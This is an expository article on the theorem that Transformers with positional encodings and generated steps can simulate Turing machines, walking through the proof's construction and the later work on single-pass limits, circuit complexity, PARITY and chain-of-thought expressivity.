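# The Turing completeness theorem for Transformers by Pérez, Barceló and Marinković, and how later work qualified it

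## The theorem and how its proof works

The Turing completeness theorem for Transformers concerns the neural-network architecture behind today's language models. It states that for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a Transformer that reproduces the machine's computation step by step. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) announced the result at the machine-learning conference ICLR in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) then published a journal version with a sharper statement, *Attention is Turing Complete*. The proof shows how to turn the rule table of any given Turing machine into the weights of a network. It involves no training, and the theorem leaves open whether training would find such weights.

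### Turing machines and the older result for recurrent networks

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states, a tape, which is an endless row of cells with one symbol in each, and a head that is on one cell at a time. A rule table called the transition function uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine the next state, the symbol to write into the cell, and whether the head then moves one cell left or right. At the start, the tape holds the input and is otherwise blank. The machine accepts the input if it reaches an accepting state, and it may also run forever. Turing machines can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can, given enough tape and time.

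A class of machines is Turing-complete if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can. This is a property of the class, so each Turing machine may have its own network. But a single fixed network can run every program if it simulates a universal Turing machine, which runs any other Turing machine from a description on its tape.

A neural network has a fixed number of units, so it needs some way to store a tape that has no limit. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, solved this for recurrent networks, whose units repeatedly compute new values from their previous ones. They stored the tape in the digits of those values. They split the tape at the head into two stacks and wrote each stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 =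 0.8125. To read the top symbol, the network multiplies the fraction by 4, subtracts 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. In this example the result is 1.25, which is clipped to 1. With 0 on top and 1 beneath, the fraction is 0.4375 and the result is −0.25, which is clipped to 0. Adding and removing symbols takes equally simple arithmetic. Siegelmann and Sontag needed 1,058 units to build a universal machine this way, and reduced the number to 886 in the 1995 journal version. The fractions need more and more digits as the tape fills.

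The Chilean group wanted a theorem of the same kind for networks that do not work by recurrence over their input. Their 2019 paper covered two such networks, the Transformer and the Neural GPU, which repeatedly updates a grid of numbers by combining each cell with its neighbours. Pérez and colleagues proved the Neural GPU Turing complete by making its grid imitate a recurrent network, to which the older theorem applies. The Neural GPU is no longer Turing complete if the edges of the grid wrap round, because it then cannot tell a repeating input of even length from one of odd length. The journal paper does not cover the Neural GPU. For the Transformer, the group simulated a Turing machine directly and stored the tape in a quite different place.

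### The parts of a Transformer that matter here

A Transformer works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The original version, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, has two halves. The encoder processes the whole input at once and turns each symbol into a vector. The decoder produces output one symbol at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the output it has already produced.

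The Transformer's encoder and decoder both look up information by attention. The position that needs information has a query, and each position it can attend to has a key and a value; all of these are vectors. A scoring function compares the query with each key, and a normalising function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values. The standard normalising function is softmax, which gives every position some positive weight. Pérez and colleagues instead use what they call hard attention, and others call average-hard attention, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the top score. For scores of 5, 5 and 3, softmax gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, whereas average-hard attention gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The proof relies mainly on two special cases. If one position alone has the top score, attention copies its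 value exactly. If all scores are equal, attention returns the unweighted average of all the values.

After attention, a small block called a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, which preserves information from earlier layers.

None of this depends on the order of the input, since shuffling the symbols leaves the weighted averages unchanged. Pérez and colleagues prove the stronger result that, without information about position, only the proportions of the symbols matter. Such a Transformer cannot distinguish aabb from aaabbb, so it cannot decide whether a string has an even number of a's, which a machine with two states and no tape can do. Yet it can decide whether a string has more a's than b's, a task beyond any machine with finitely many states and no tape. The journal version prints the wrong proof of this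 last claim. The correct proof, in the appendix of the 2019 paper, counts +1 for each a and −1 for each b and takes the average. A positional encoding supplies the missing information about order by adding numbers to each symbol's vector that indicate the symbol's position.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 6 of the journal paper reads: "The class of Transformer networks with positional encodings is Turing complete." The theorem also states that this remains true with a single encoder layer and three decoder layers, and with a positional encoding whose only non-constant values at position n are n, 1/n and 1/n².

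A network accepts a string if one of the vectors it outputs belongs to a chosen set of final vectors. There is no limit on how many vectors it can output before reaching one. If the Turing machine runs forever, so does the network, and it never outputs a final vector. The theorem can therefore cover even problems for which a machine can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

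Pérez and colleagues also require that the initial embedding, which turns symbols into vectors, and the test for a final vector be easy to compute. Otherwise, either one could solve the problem in place of the Transformer. They also require every output vector to stand for a letter of some finite alphabet. This prevents the decoder from writing its tape into the digits of an output and reading it back at the next step, which is roughly what a recurrent network does in the older proof.

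### The simulation, step by step

The decoder writes out the steps of the computation and, whenever it needs the content of a tape cell, works it out from those steps. *Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame (2024), explains that the Transformer can store only the steps it has written, not the tape itself, which makes these steps the forerunner of what people now call chain of thought.

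Each output vector records one step of the Turing machine's run. The vector for step i holds the machine's state at that step, the symbol under the head, and the direction of the previous move. States and symbols appear as one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the item. The vector omits the symbol that the machine writes at step i, because the state and the symbol read determine it. Given the vectors for steps 0 to i, the network has to produce the vector for step i + 1.

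The encoder only stores each input symbol as a value, with the symbol's position in the key, so that the decoder can fetch any symbol by its position. Each key's score is the negative of the distance between its position and the requested one, so the requested symbol scores highest. The construction assumes that the Turing machine starts on a blank cell just left of the input and first moves right across the input. During this pass, the decoder fetches one input symbol per step.

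The first decoder layer applies the transition function. Its feed-forward network first combines two one-hot vectors, one for the state and one for the symbol, into a single one-hot vector for the pair. For example, suppose a machine with two states and two symbols is in its second state and reading the first symbol. The network repeats the state vector (0, 1) once for each symbol and adds 1 to every entry in the copy for the symbol being read, which gives (1, 2, 0, 1). Subtracting 1 from every entry and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 leaves (0, 1, 0, 0), where the 1 marks the pair. Multiplying this vector by a fixed matrix with one row per pair gives the next state, the symbol to write and the move. The layer does the same calculation for every past entry, which recovers the symbol the machine wrote at each step.

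The second decoder layer locates the head. If the head starts at cell 0, its current cell is the sum of all moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. Attention can average the moves but not add them, so the layer sets all queries and keys to zero, which makes every score the same and produces the average. At step i this gives c(i+1)/(i+1), where c(k) is the cell under the head at step k. Neither this layer nor the feed-forward blocks can multiply by i + 1 to get the cell number, so the next layer has to work with the fraction.

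The third decoder layer finds the latest earlier step at which the head stood on cell c(i+1) and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then. The cell still contains that symbol because nothing can have changed it since.

A last feed-forward network selects the symbol under the head from three candidates. During the opening sweep, it takes the symbol from the encoder. After that, it takes the blank if the head has never visited the cell, and otherwise the symbol that the third layer found. This completes the new diary entry, which the decoder outputs before the cycle starts again.

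The vectors have 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 components, where |Q| is the machine's number of states and |Σ| its number of symbols. A machine with ten states and four symbols needs vectors with 47 components. A longer input or computation increases the number of vectors but not their width.

### The lookup in numbers

The third layer is the delicate part because it must find the latest visit to the right cell. Suppose the input has two symbols. The head visits cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 at steps 0 to 3, turns back to cell 2 at step 4, goes to cell 3 at step 5 and returns to cell 2 at step 6. At step 5, the network must determine which symbol the head will read at step 6. The six moves are +1, +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, which equals c(6)/6.

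Write e_k for 1/(k+1). The query at step 5 has the components c(6)/6, 1/6 and 1/108, and the key for an earlier step j has the components e_j, −c(j)·e_j and e_j². This is where the proof uses the positional values 1/n and 1/n². Multiplying query and key component by component and adding up gives

e_5·e_j·(c(6) − c(j) + e_5·e_j/3).

The score is minus the absolute value of this quantity, so the step that brings it closest to zero wins.

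| Step j | Cell c(j) | c(6) − c(j) | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.3426 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0856 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00103 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −0.0411 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.00037 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | −0.0275 |

The difference c(6) − c(j) is zero for the right cell, leaving only the tiny last term, and at least 1 in size for any wrong cell. Pérez and colleagues show that this is always enough to tell them apart, since at step i the quantity is at most 1/3 of e_i² for the right cell and at least 2/3 of e_i² for a wrong one. The last term also makes the network choose the latest visit to the right cell. It shrinks as j grows, so it is smaller for step 4 than for step 2, and the network copies what the machine wrote at step 4.

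The most recent visit scores higher by about 0.00066. When the head moves back and forth in this way late in a long computation, the gap between the scores of the last two visits shrinks in inverse proportion to roughly the fifth power of the number of steps. At step 1,000 it is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Average-hard attention gives all the weight to the highest score, however small the gap, so the proof works with exact arithmetic.

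If the head had moved right at step 5, it would have reached cell 4 for the first time. Step 5 would then have the smallest quantity, 0.0280, compared with 0.0422 for step 3. The most recent step always has the smallest quantity when the cell is new, because a new cell lies to the right of every cell visited so far. The head moves at every step, so the most recent step cannot be an earlier visit to the same cell. If the lookup returns that step, the cell must be new, and the final network outputs a blank.

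The theorem itself does not require such thin margins. The proof in *Transformers with intermediate steps* first uses a separate lookup to recover the head's cell as a whole number, then searches for the latest visit to that cell. Its margins shrink only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, to about 0.001 at step 1,000. But it needs an additional attention layer and uses the squares of the positions, which grow much faster than the positions themselves.

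### The assumptions

The Transformer of the theorem differs from the one that engineers build in several ways:

- All weights and internal values are exact rational numbers, with as many digits as they need. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the running time, but Pérez and colleagues argue that with any fixed number of bits the theorem fails.
- Attention is average-hard. The authors call this choice "fundamental" for their proof. Softmax does not even fit their definitions, because it produces irrational numbers.
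- The score is −|q·k|, where q·k is the usual product of query and key. A small feed-forward network can compute it, but ordinary Transformers use the product itself, which rewards large values and not values near zero. The Notre Dame proof manages with the ordinary product.
- The positional values are n, 1/n and 1/n², where Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines. The first of them grows without limit.
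- Residual connections carry information from layer to layer. Real Transformers have them too, and Pérez and colleagues leave open whether completeness depends on them.
- There is no layer normalisation, the step in real Transformers that rescales each vector to a standard size. It would disturb the exact values that the lookup compares.
- The decoder may produce as many vectors as the computation takes, and it can attend to all of them.

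Other departures are minor. The feed-forward blocks use a nonstandard clipping function, but it can be written exactly as relu(x) − relu(x − 1), where relu is the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This substitution adds one layer. Some feed-forward blocks are also deeper than the usual two layers. The decoder always outputs one definite symbol, while a language model normally draws from a probability distribution. This difference disappears if the language model takes the most probable symbol each time.

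## What a Transformer cannot do in a single pass

Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a Transformer that has to answer straight away fails at some very simple problems. One of them is PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. A machine with two states and no tape recognises PARITY by switching state at every 1. The theorem provides a Transformer that imitates this machine, which is consistent with Hahn's result because the theorem allows the Transformer to write as many steps as it needs before it answers.

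Hahn's results do not contradict the Turing completeness theorem, because the two concern different uses of the network. Hahn's Transformer reads the input, runs through its layers once and gives its answer at the last position. The decoder in the theorem can run through its layers any number of times and read back what it wrote. Hahn drew this distinction himself. In a brief reply in the journal version of their paper, Pérez and colleagues did not dispute his proofs, but wrote that he had studied the encoder as a recogniser of formal languages, while they had studied the Transformer as a general computing device.

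### Fixing a few symbols to capture attention

Hahn's stronger result is about unique-hard attention, in which each attention head (one of several attention operations that a layer runs in parallel) copies from the single top-scoring position, or the leftmost one if there is a tie. Hahn proves that for all sufficiently long inputs, one can fix 10% of the symbols so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c depends on the network but not on the length of the input. The same holds for any other percentage above zero in place of 10%.

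The proof removes the layers one at a time. For each head in the first layer, Hahn ranks the positions by the highest score that each could reach. If one of the top-ranked positions holds the symbol that gives it its highest score, the head never attends to any position ranked below it. Fixing a single symbol can limit many heads in this way, and a probabilistic argument shows that fixing a small share of the input symbols is enough to limit them all. Each output of the first layer then depends on only a few input symbols, so Hahn can treat the first layer as part of the input and repeat the argument on the next layer until none are left.

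Such a network cannot compute PARITY, because flipping a bit that the network ignores changes the right answer but not the network's answer. It cannot recognise balanced brackets either. Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing ones, so that the middle determines whether the whole string is balanced. The network reads too few symbols of the middle to distinguish the two cases. It can, however, recognise strings that consist only of 1s, because a single 0 is enough to reject a string and a head can find it.

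This result holds even with unlimited precision and any feed-forward network. It does not cover the average-hard attention used in the theorem, which can measure what proportion of the symbols are 1s.

### Softmax attention and fading confidence

Softmax gives every position some weight, so fixed symbols cannot capture all of the attention. Hahn's second argument relies on this weight being spread across many positions. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, no position out of 1,001 can receive more than about 0.73% of the weight. Changing one symbol therefore has little effect on what other positions retrieve. Hahn shows that it changes the final output by at most C/n, where n is the input length and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights and number of layers.

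Two strings that differ in one bit need opposite answers for PARITY, but the network's outputs for them move closer together as the strings get longer, so its predicted probabilities approach those of a guess. For strings of round and square brackets, the network's error stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount because it cannot reliably predict which type to close.

Strobl, Merrill and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that this second result rests on two conditions. First, a change in the input to any operation within a position must cause at most a proportional change in its output. Second, the network counts as successful only if its error approaches zero as the input gets longer, so a network that always gives the right answer, but with a probability barely above one half, would fail. Hahn's limits also concern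 a single network that has to handle inputs of all lengths. He notes that for any given maximum length, there is a Transformer that makes no mistakes.

### A Transformer that recognises PARITY

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer softmax Transformer that recognises PARITY for inputs of every length. Its positional encoding consists of the position i divided by the number of positions n, and a value that alternates between +1 and −1.

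The string 10110 has three 1s and, with a start marker at position 0, fills six positions. The first layer attends equally to all of them and computes the share of 1s, which is 3/6. At each position i, a feed-forward network compares this share with i/6. It outputs 1/6 at position 3, because there are three 1s, and 0 everywhere else. The second layer has one head that gives more weight to odd positions and another that gives more weight to even positions, and it subtracts the second head's output from the first's. Position 3 is odd, so the result is positive and the network accepts.

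The result is also tiny. For an even number of positions, its size is 2·tanh(a)/n², where the constant a sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With a = 1, the network accepts 10110 with probability 0.511. With 1,000 positions, the probability for a string in PARITY is 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it correctly classified all their test strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

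This version keeps the smooth operations and drops the condition that the error must vanish. A second version does the reverse by adding layer normalisation, which scales the result to a fixed size, however small it was, and preserves its sign. The error can then be made arbitrarily small at every length, but the operation is not smooth, because its output jumps when the result crosses zero. Practical implementations add a small constant ε before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. This makes normalisation smooth again, so Hahn's limit applies again.

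A weakness of both versions is that every position needs the total length to compute i/n. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this requirement with a three-layer network. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, then gave a four-layer network that also works when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in a decoder. It uses softmax and no layer normalisation. In essence, it puts almost all its attention on the position whose number equals the count of 1s and checks whether that position is even or odd. Its confidence does not fall as inputs get longer. Hahn's dilution argument does not apply because it needs attention scores that stay within a fixed range, and here the scores grow with the positional values, which grow with the position.

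### Circuits of constant depth

PARITY is therefore not the limit of a single pass with softmax attention. To find out what is, researchers compared Transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Three classes of problems matter here:

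- **AC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate can have any number of inputs.
- **TC0** also allows majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1.
- **NC1** allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in AC0 is in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is in NC1. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that PARITY is not in AC0. It is in TC0 because majority gates can check in parallel whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n, and more gates can then determine whether the count is odd.

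A Transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit because its number of layers is fixed. Within a layer, all positions work in parallel, and each needs only to add up many numbers, multiply, divide, compare and compute exponentials. Circuits with majority gates can do each of these in constant depth, provided the numbers are not too long. Stacking a fixed number of layers multiplies the depth by a constant, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

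Researchers proved the resulting bounds over three years, and Strobl and colleagues describe the earlier ones. In 2022, Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank showed that Transformers with unique-hard attention recognise only languages in AC0. Their proof uses the fact that each position needs only a logarithmic number of bits. Hahn's result on PARITY is a special case of theirs. In the same year, William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith placed Transformers with average-hard attention and limited precision in TC0.

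Their result still allowed the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated, and such a family can solve even some undecidable problems. In a uniform family, a single efficient procedure describes all the circuits. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that softmax Transformers are in uniform TC0 if the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough precision to spread attention evenly over a long input.

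That left open whether more precise networks could exceed this limit. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that average-hard attention without layer normalisation stays in uniform TC0 even with exact rational numbers. Adding n fractions with different denominators can take about n times as many bits as each fraction has, so after L layers the numbers may need on the order of n^L times as many bits as the positional values. That is still polynomial, so constant-depth circuits can handle it. Chiang's proof also covers softmax attention with any polynomial number of bits, and exact softmax networks unless the margin between accepting and rejecting shrinks faster than 2^(−p(n)) for every polynomial p.

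Chiang's result means that a single pass stays within TC0 even with the average-hard attention and exact arithmetic used in the Turing completeness proof, so Turing completeness depends on the generated steps.

### Shuffling five objects

Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a long list rearranges them. The task is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. A machine without a tape can do this easily by keeping track of the cups' current arrangement, since only 120 arrangements are possible. Counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough, because their order matters.

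A faster method is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 instructions and twenty for a million. That puts the problem in NC1. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a Transformer has the same number of layers for every list.

In 1989, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim that a Transformer cannot solve the cup problem in a single pass depends on this conjecture.

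Chiang notes that, for average-hard attention, the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ settles almost exactly which regular languages a single pass can recognise. Regular languages are those that a machine with finitely many states and no tape can recognise. Some are as hard as the cup problem, and a single pass cannot recognise these if the conjecture is true. It can recognise all the others, including PARITY, given suitable positional encodings.

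Proving such limits for softmax without the conjecture may be very hard. Hahn had already pointed out that proving softmax Transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would solve a major open problem about TC0 and NC1. In 2026, however, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved unconditionally that no one-layer Transformer recognises PARITY, whatever its precision or positional encoding. The attention output in such a Transformer is a ratio of two linear functions of the input bits, so on an average string of n bits, only about √n of them, up to a logarithmic factor, can change the answer when flipped. But flipping any bit changes the answer to PARITY. Chiang and Cholak's Transformer recognises PARITY with two layers, so two is the minimum.

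### Why training rarely finds PARITY

Training may fail to find a suitable set of weights even when one exists. Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal reported in 2020 that Transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 bits, while recurrent networks learned it easily. Chiang and Cholak trained networks with the same number of layers and heads as their own construction, and these also failed under many different settings. They then varied the one weight in their working solution that computes the share of 1s. The error rose and fell so rapidly that training, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error, would have little chance of finding the right value.

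Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this problem extends beyond a single construction. As the input gets longer, each bit has less influence on the averages that attention computes. For a change in any one bit to reverse the answer, as PARITY requires, the network needs ever larger weights or ever stronger magnification by layer normalisation. On sufficiently long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights of a network that computes PARITY disrupts this magnification and causes large errors on average. This helps explain why networks that learn PARITY on short strings fail on longer ones.

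Hahn and Rofin tested the theory on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with a separate network for each length and ten random starts for each. They measured sharpness, which is how much the output changes when all weights shift slightly at random. For PARITY, sharpness rose steadily with length. For easier tasks, such as deciding whether most bits are 1, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Some networks did learn PARITY at these lengths. At 25 bits, 39 runs succeeded, and sharpness rose steeply just as the error fell to zero. The measurements exclude failed runs. The theorem concerns encoders on very long inputs, and it describes the solutions rather than the course of training.

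*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) extends the explanation to multiplication and finding a median, which are also in TC0 and have sensitivity that grows in proportion to the input length. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) likewise links the difficulty of PARITY to the rapidly oscillating function that the feed-forward part of the network has to approximate.

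The difficulty largely disappears when the network can write intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin trained a Transformer to output, after each bit, the parity of the bits so far, and sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits.

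## Generated steps as memory: chain of thought and the growing context

The Transformer in the Turing completeness theorem keeps its memory in the sequence it writes, because each output comes from a finite alphabet and can hold only a fixed amount of information. For a Turing machine with ten states and four symbols, each output is one of at most 80 combinations of state, symbol and direction, which is less than seven bits.

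Pérez and colleagues described their result differently. They called the Transformer Turing complete "à la Siegelmann and Sontag", meaning that its power comes from computing and accessing dense internal representations of the data. The comparison is fair in that the Transformer and Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network both have a fixed number of weights and no separate memory. But the recurrent network needs about a million base-4 digits to store a tape of a million symbols. The Transformer's numbers only have to keep track of positions, and 20 bits are enough to count a million steps. The label better fits a 2020 proof by Satwik Bhattamishra, Arkil Patel and Navin Goyal. As Strobl and colleagues explain, that proof makes a Transformer imitate a recurrent network and then relies on Siegelmann and Sontag's construction.

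### The theorem as a result about chain of thought

In their 2024 survey, Strobl and colleagues sort Transformers into three levels of power. Encoders with unique-hard attention are the weakest, within AC0. Encoders with average-hard or softmax attention appear to lie between AC0 and TC0. Only Transformers that write intermediate steps before they answer reach the level of Turing machines. According to the survey, the Transformers of Pérez and colleagues recognise exactly the languages that Turing machines recognise if the number of intermediate steps is unlimited, and at least everything in P if that number is polynomial in the input length. P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

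In their Notre Dame lecture slides, *Transformers and Turing Machines*, Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024) label their opening sentence, "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!", too informal. Their corrected version is that a decoder with average-hard attention, positional encodings and intermediate steps can simulate a Turing machine. There is no encoder, so the decoder receives the input as a prompt and continues it. One example is a machine that accepts a string of 1s if its length is a power of two. Given the input 11, the decoder writes six triples, each consisting of a state, a written symbol and a move, and then a symbol for "accept".

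By 2026 this reading was standard. *SoftMax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, for instance, describes the earlier result as one about hard-attention Transformers with chain of thought.

### What a given number of steps buys

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) treated generated steps as a resource, like time or memory on an ordinary computer. Their decoder reads n symbols, writes t(n) more and then answers. The number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of n + t(n).

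| Generated steps | Enough for | Never more than |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic in n | No known problem beyond a single pass | Problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Linear in n | All regular languages, and anything a Turing machine can do in linear time | Problems solvable with linear memory |
| Polynomial in n | All of P | P |

For an input of a million symbols, a logarithmic number of steps means about 20. A program that imitates the decoder has to store only the 20 symbols generated in those steps and a small workspace that it can erase after each pass, so logarithmic memory is enough. Deciding whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point of a network to another probably takes more memory than that. A decoder can solve this problem in about n² steps by searching the network.

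A decoder can solve the five-cups problem in linearly many steps, but probably not in a single pass. It writes down the arrangement of the cups after each instruction. Each new symbol depends only on the previous arrangement and one instruction, so a fixed number of layers is enough, and a list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,001 steps. Linearly many steps are probably not enough to recognize every context-free language, the kind defined by a grammar with nested phrases. If they were, these languages could be parsed in roughly quadratic time, which is faster than any known method.

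A decoder that generates polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. It can simulate a Turing machine one step at a time, so a computation of n³ steps takes about n³ generated steps. The 2021 journal paper already contained this direction. Merrill and Sabharwal added the converse by showing that an ordinary computer can simulate the decoder without much extra time. The decoder makes n + t(n) passes, and in each one an attention head compares the current position with at most n + t(n) positions. For 1,000 input symbols and 9,000 generated ones, that is at most 100 million comparisons per head. If t(n) is polynomial, the total is too, so the decoder cannot solve any problem outside P.

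Merrill and Sabharwal believe this is the first exact match between a type of Transformer and a standard complexity class. They warn that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical, and that their constructions do not show that a model can learn to use its steps well.

Guhao Feng and colleagues had shown in 2023, according to Strobl and colleagues, that a decoder with polynomially many steps can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve linear equations modulo a prime. A single pass can do neither if TC0 and NC1 differ. Their method extends to a class of dynamic-programming algorithms, which build a solution from the answers to smaller problems. But the weights of their decoders depend on the input length. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues obtained a related result for finite precision. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, generated steps let a Transformer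 with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require ever more layers.

### A lookup that uses layer normalisation

The simulation by Merrill and Sabharwal follows the same plan as the older proof but uses fewer special devices. It has no encoder, uses the ordinary dot product of query and key as its attention score, and does not need the positional values n, 1/n and 1/n². It also includes layer normalisation, which the older proof had to leave out, and uses it to find the right tape cell.

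As in the older proof, the network represents the current cell c at step i only as the fraction c/i. Merrill and Sabharwal form the vector (c/i, 1/i, −c/i, −1/i) and scale it to length 1. Scaling cancels the factor 1/i, so the result depends only on the cell. For cell 2 it is (0.632, 0.316, −0.632, −0.316) at every step. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and smaller otherwise, for example 0.990 for cells 2 and 3. Attention can therefore find earlier visits to a cell directly, and a further term based on position makes it select the latest one. The network computes 1/i by attending equally to the earlier positions, where only the start marker contributes a 1.

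The margins are still small. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, the product is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, and the construction keeps average-hard attention, which can act on such small differences. It also requires that no position attend to itself and that each layer be able to normalise a selected part of its vector, whereas standard Transformers normalise the whole vector. The upper limits in the table hold with or without these requirements.

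### How many steps particular problems need

A Turing machine has to read all n bits to check that they are all 1s, but a Transformer can check this with one attention head and no generated steps. Imitating a Turing machine may therefore take far more steps than a problem requires. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Alireza Amiri, Xinting Huang, Mark Rofin and Michael Hahn proved that with unique-hard attention, PARITY needs a number of steps at least proportional to n.

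Their proof extends Hahn's method of fixing some input symbols so that attention goes to them. If the decoder writes far fewer than n symbols, one can fix part of the input so that every written symbol, and therefore the answer, is already determined. Many input bits remain free, so the decoder fails on PARITY for the same reason as in Hahn's proof. Similar arguments show that computing the middle digit of a product or the median takes at least linearly many steps. The school method of multiplication takes about n² steps, but the group found a chain of about n log n steps that uses the Fourier transform. With unique-hard attention, a regular language needs either no steps or at least linearly many.

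The content of the decoder's output matters as well as its length. If the decoder can write only dots before its answer, it gets extra passes but has nowhere to store a result. Amiri and colleagues proved that, with unique-hard attention, computing PARITY this way takes more dots than any polynomial in n, whereas a chain that records the parity so far takes only about n symbols. In their experiments, dots also did not help a trained Transformer handle longer strings. This is strong evidence that generated steps help with PARITY because they store intermediate results.

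The group also trained Transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and left out part of the chain. The models still succeeded when they wrote the parity after every second or third bit, but generally not with larger gaps. These limits may not carry over to other kinds of attention, since softmax Transformers can recognise PARITY with no steps. It is still open whether another type of Transformer could both solve such problems with much shorter chains and learn to do so.

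Language models do not always write out the steps that these proofs count. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives sample answers from GPT-5.2, with its separate reasoning mode turned off, when asked whether most of 25 bits are 1s. In one, the model gave only a total, 13, which was wrong. Even when prompted to count bit by bit, it sometimes declined to show the count.

### One model or a family of models

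The Turing machine simulations described so far let the decoder attend to everything it has read and written, however long that becomes. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position: The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that no real model works this way. A deployed model has a fixed context window and a fixed number of bits per value. If either grows with the input, they argue, the proof describes a family of models of different sizes, not a single machine. They compare this to circuits. In 1972 John Savage showed that for any computation of T steps, some circuit of size about T² computes the same result for inputs of one length, but this does not make any single circuit universal.

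The paper by Cui and colleagues develops a blog post by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023). He reviewed sixteen papers and concluded that five wrongly claimed Turing completeness, while eight described Turing-complete models that differ from Transformers in critical ways. He also withdrew an argument from his first version that a Transformer has a maximum window and so can have only finitely many states. He had learned that the architecture sets no maximum, because the same weights can process a sequence of any length, even if they perform poorly on long ones. He does not object to growing precision either, and compares it to moving a program to a computer with more memory. Cui and colleagues base their case on a limit that Akhlaghpour no longer considers part of the model.

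The comparison with circuits does not fit the theorem well, because a circuit built for 100 bits cannot take another bit, while the theorem's Transformer can. For a given Turing machine, the Transformer's weights, vector width, number of layers and positional encoding formula are the same for every input. Only the sequence and the size of the numbers grow.

Strobl and colleagues consider weights that depend on the input length a stronger assumption, because training would then have to produce a different network for each maximum length. This objection applies much more directly to the decoders of Feng and colleagues than to those of Pérez and colleagues or Merrill and Sabharwal. It also applies to anyone who cites the theorem as proof that a deployed model with a fixed context window is Turing complete.

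### What a fixed window can do

A model with a fixed window needs a way to handle longer texts. Cui and colleagues therefore analyse the model together with its context manager, the software that decides which part of the text enters the window. They keep the window, weights and precision fixed and change only the manager.

One common method is for the model to replace the contents of a full window with a short summary and continue with the next part of the input, much as coding agents compact a long session. The system can carry forward at most one window of text, and there are only finitely many possible windows. It therefore has no more power than a machine with constant memory and can recognise only regular languages. It cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal or whether a binary addition is correct. However, a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols and a window of 128,000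 allow 10^640,000 possible windows, so the limit has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length.

Another method keeps the text in a queue. The window covers the first few symbols, the model's next symbol goes to the back, and the symbol at the front drops out. The queue never grows longer than the input, so the system cannot compute more than a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the input length. Cui and colleagues show that it can match such a machine even with a window of two symbols.

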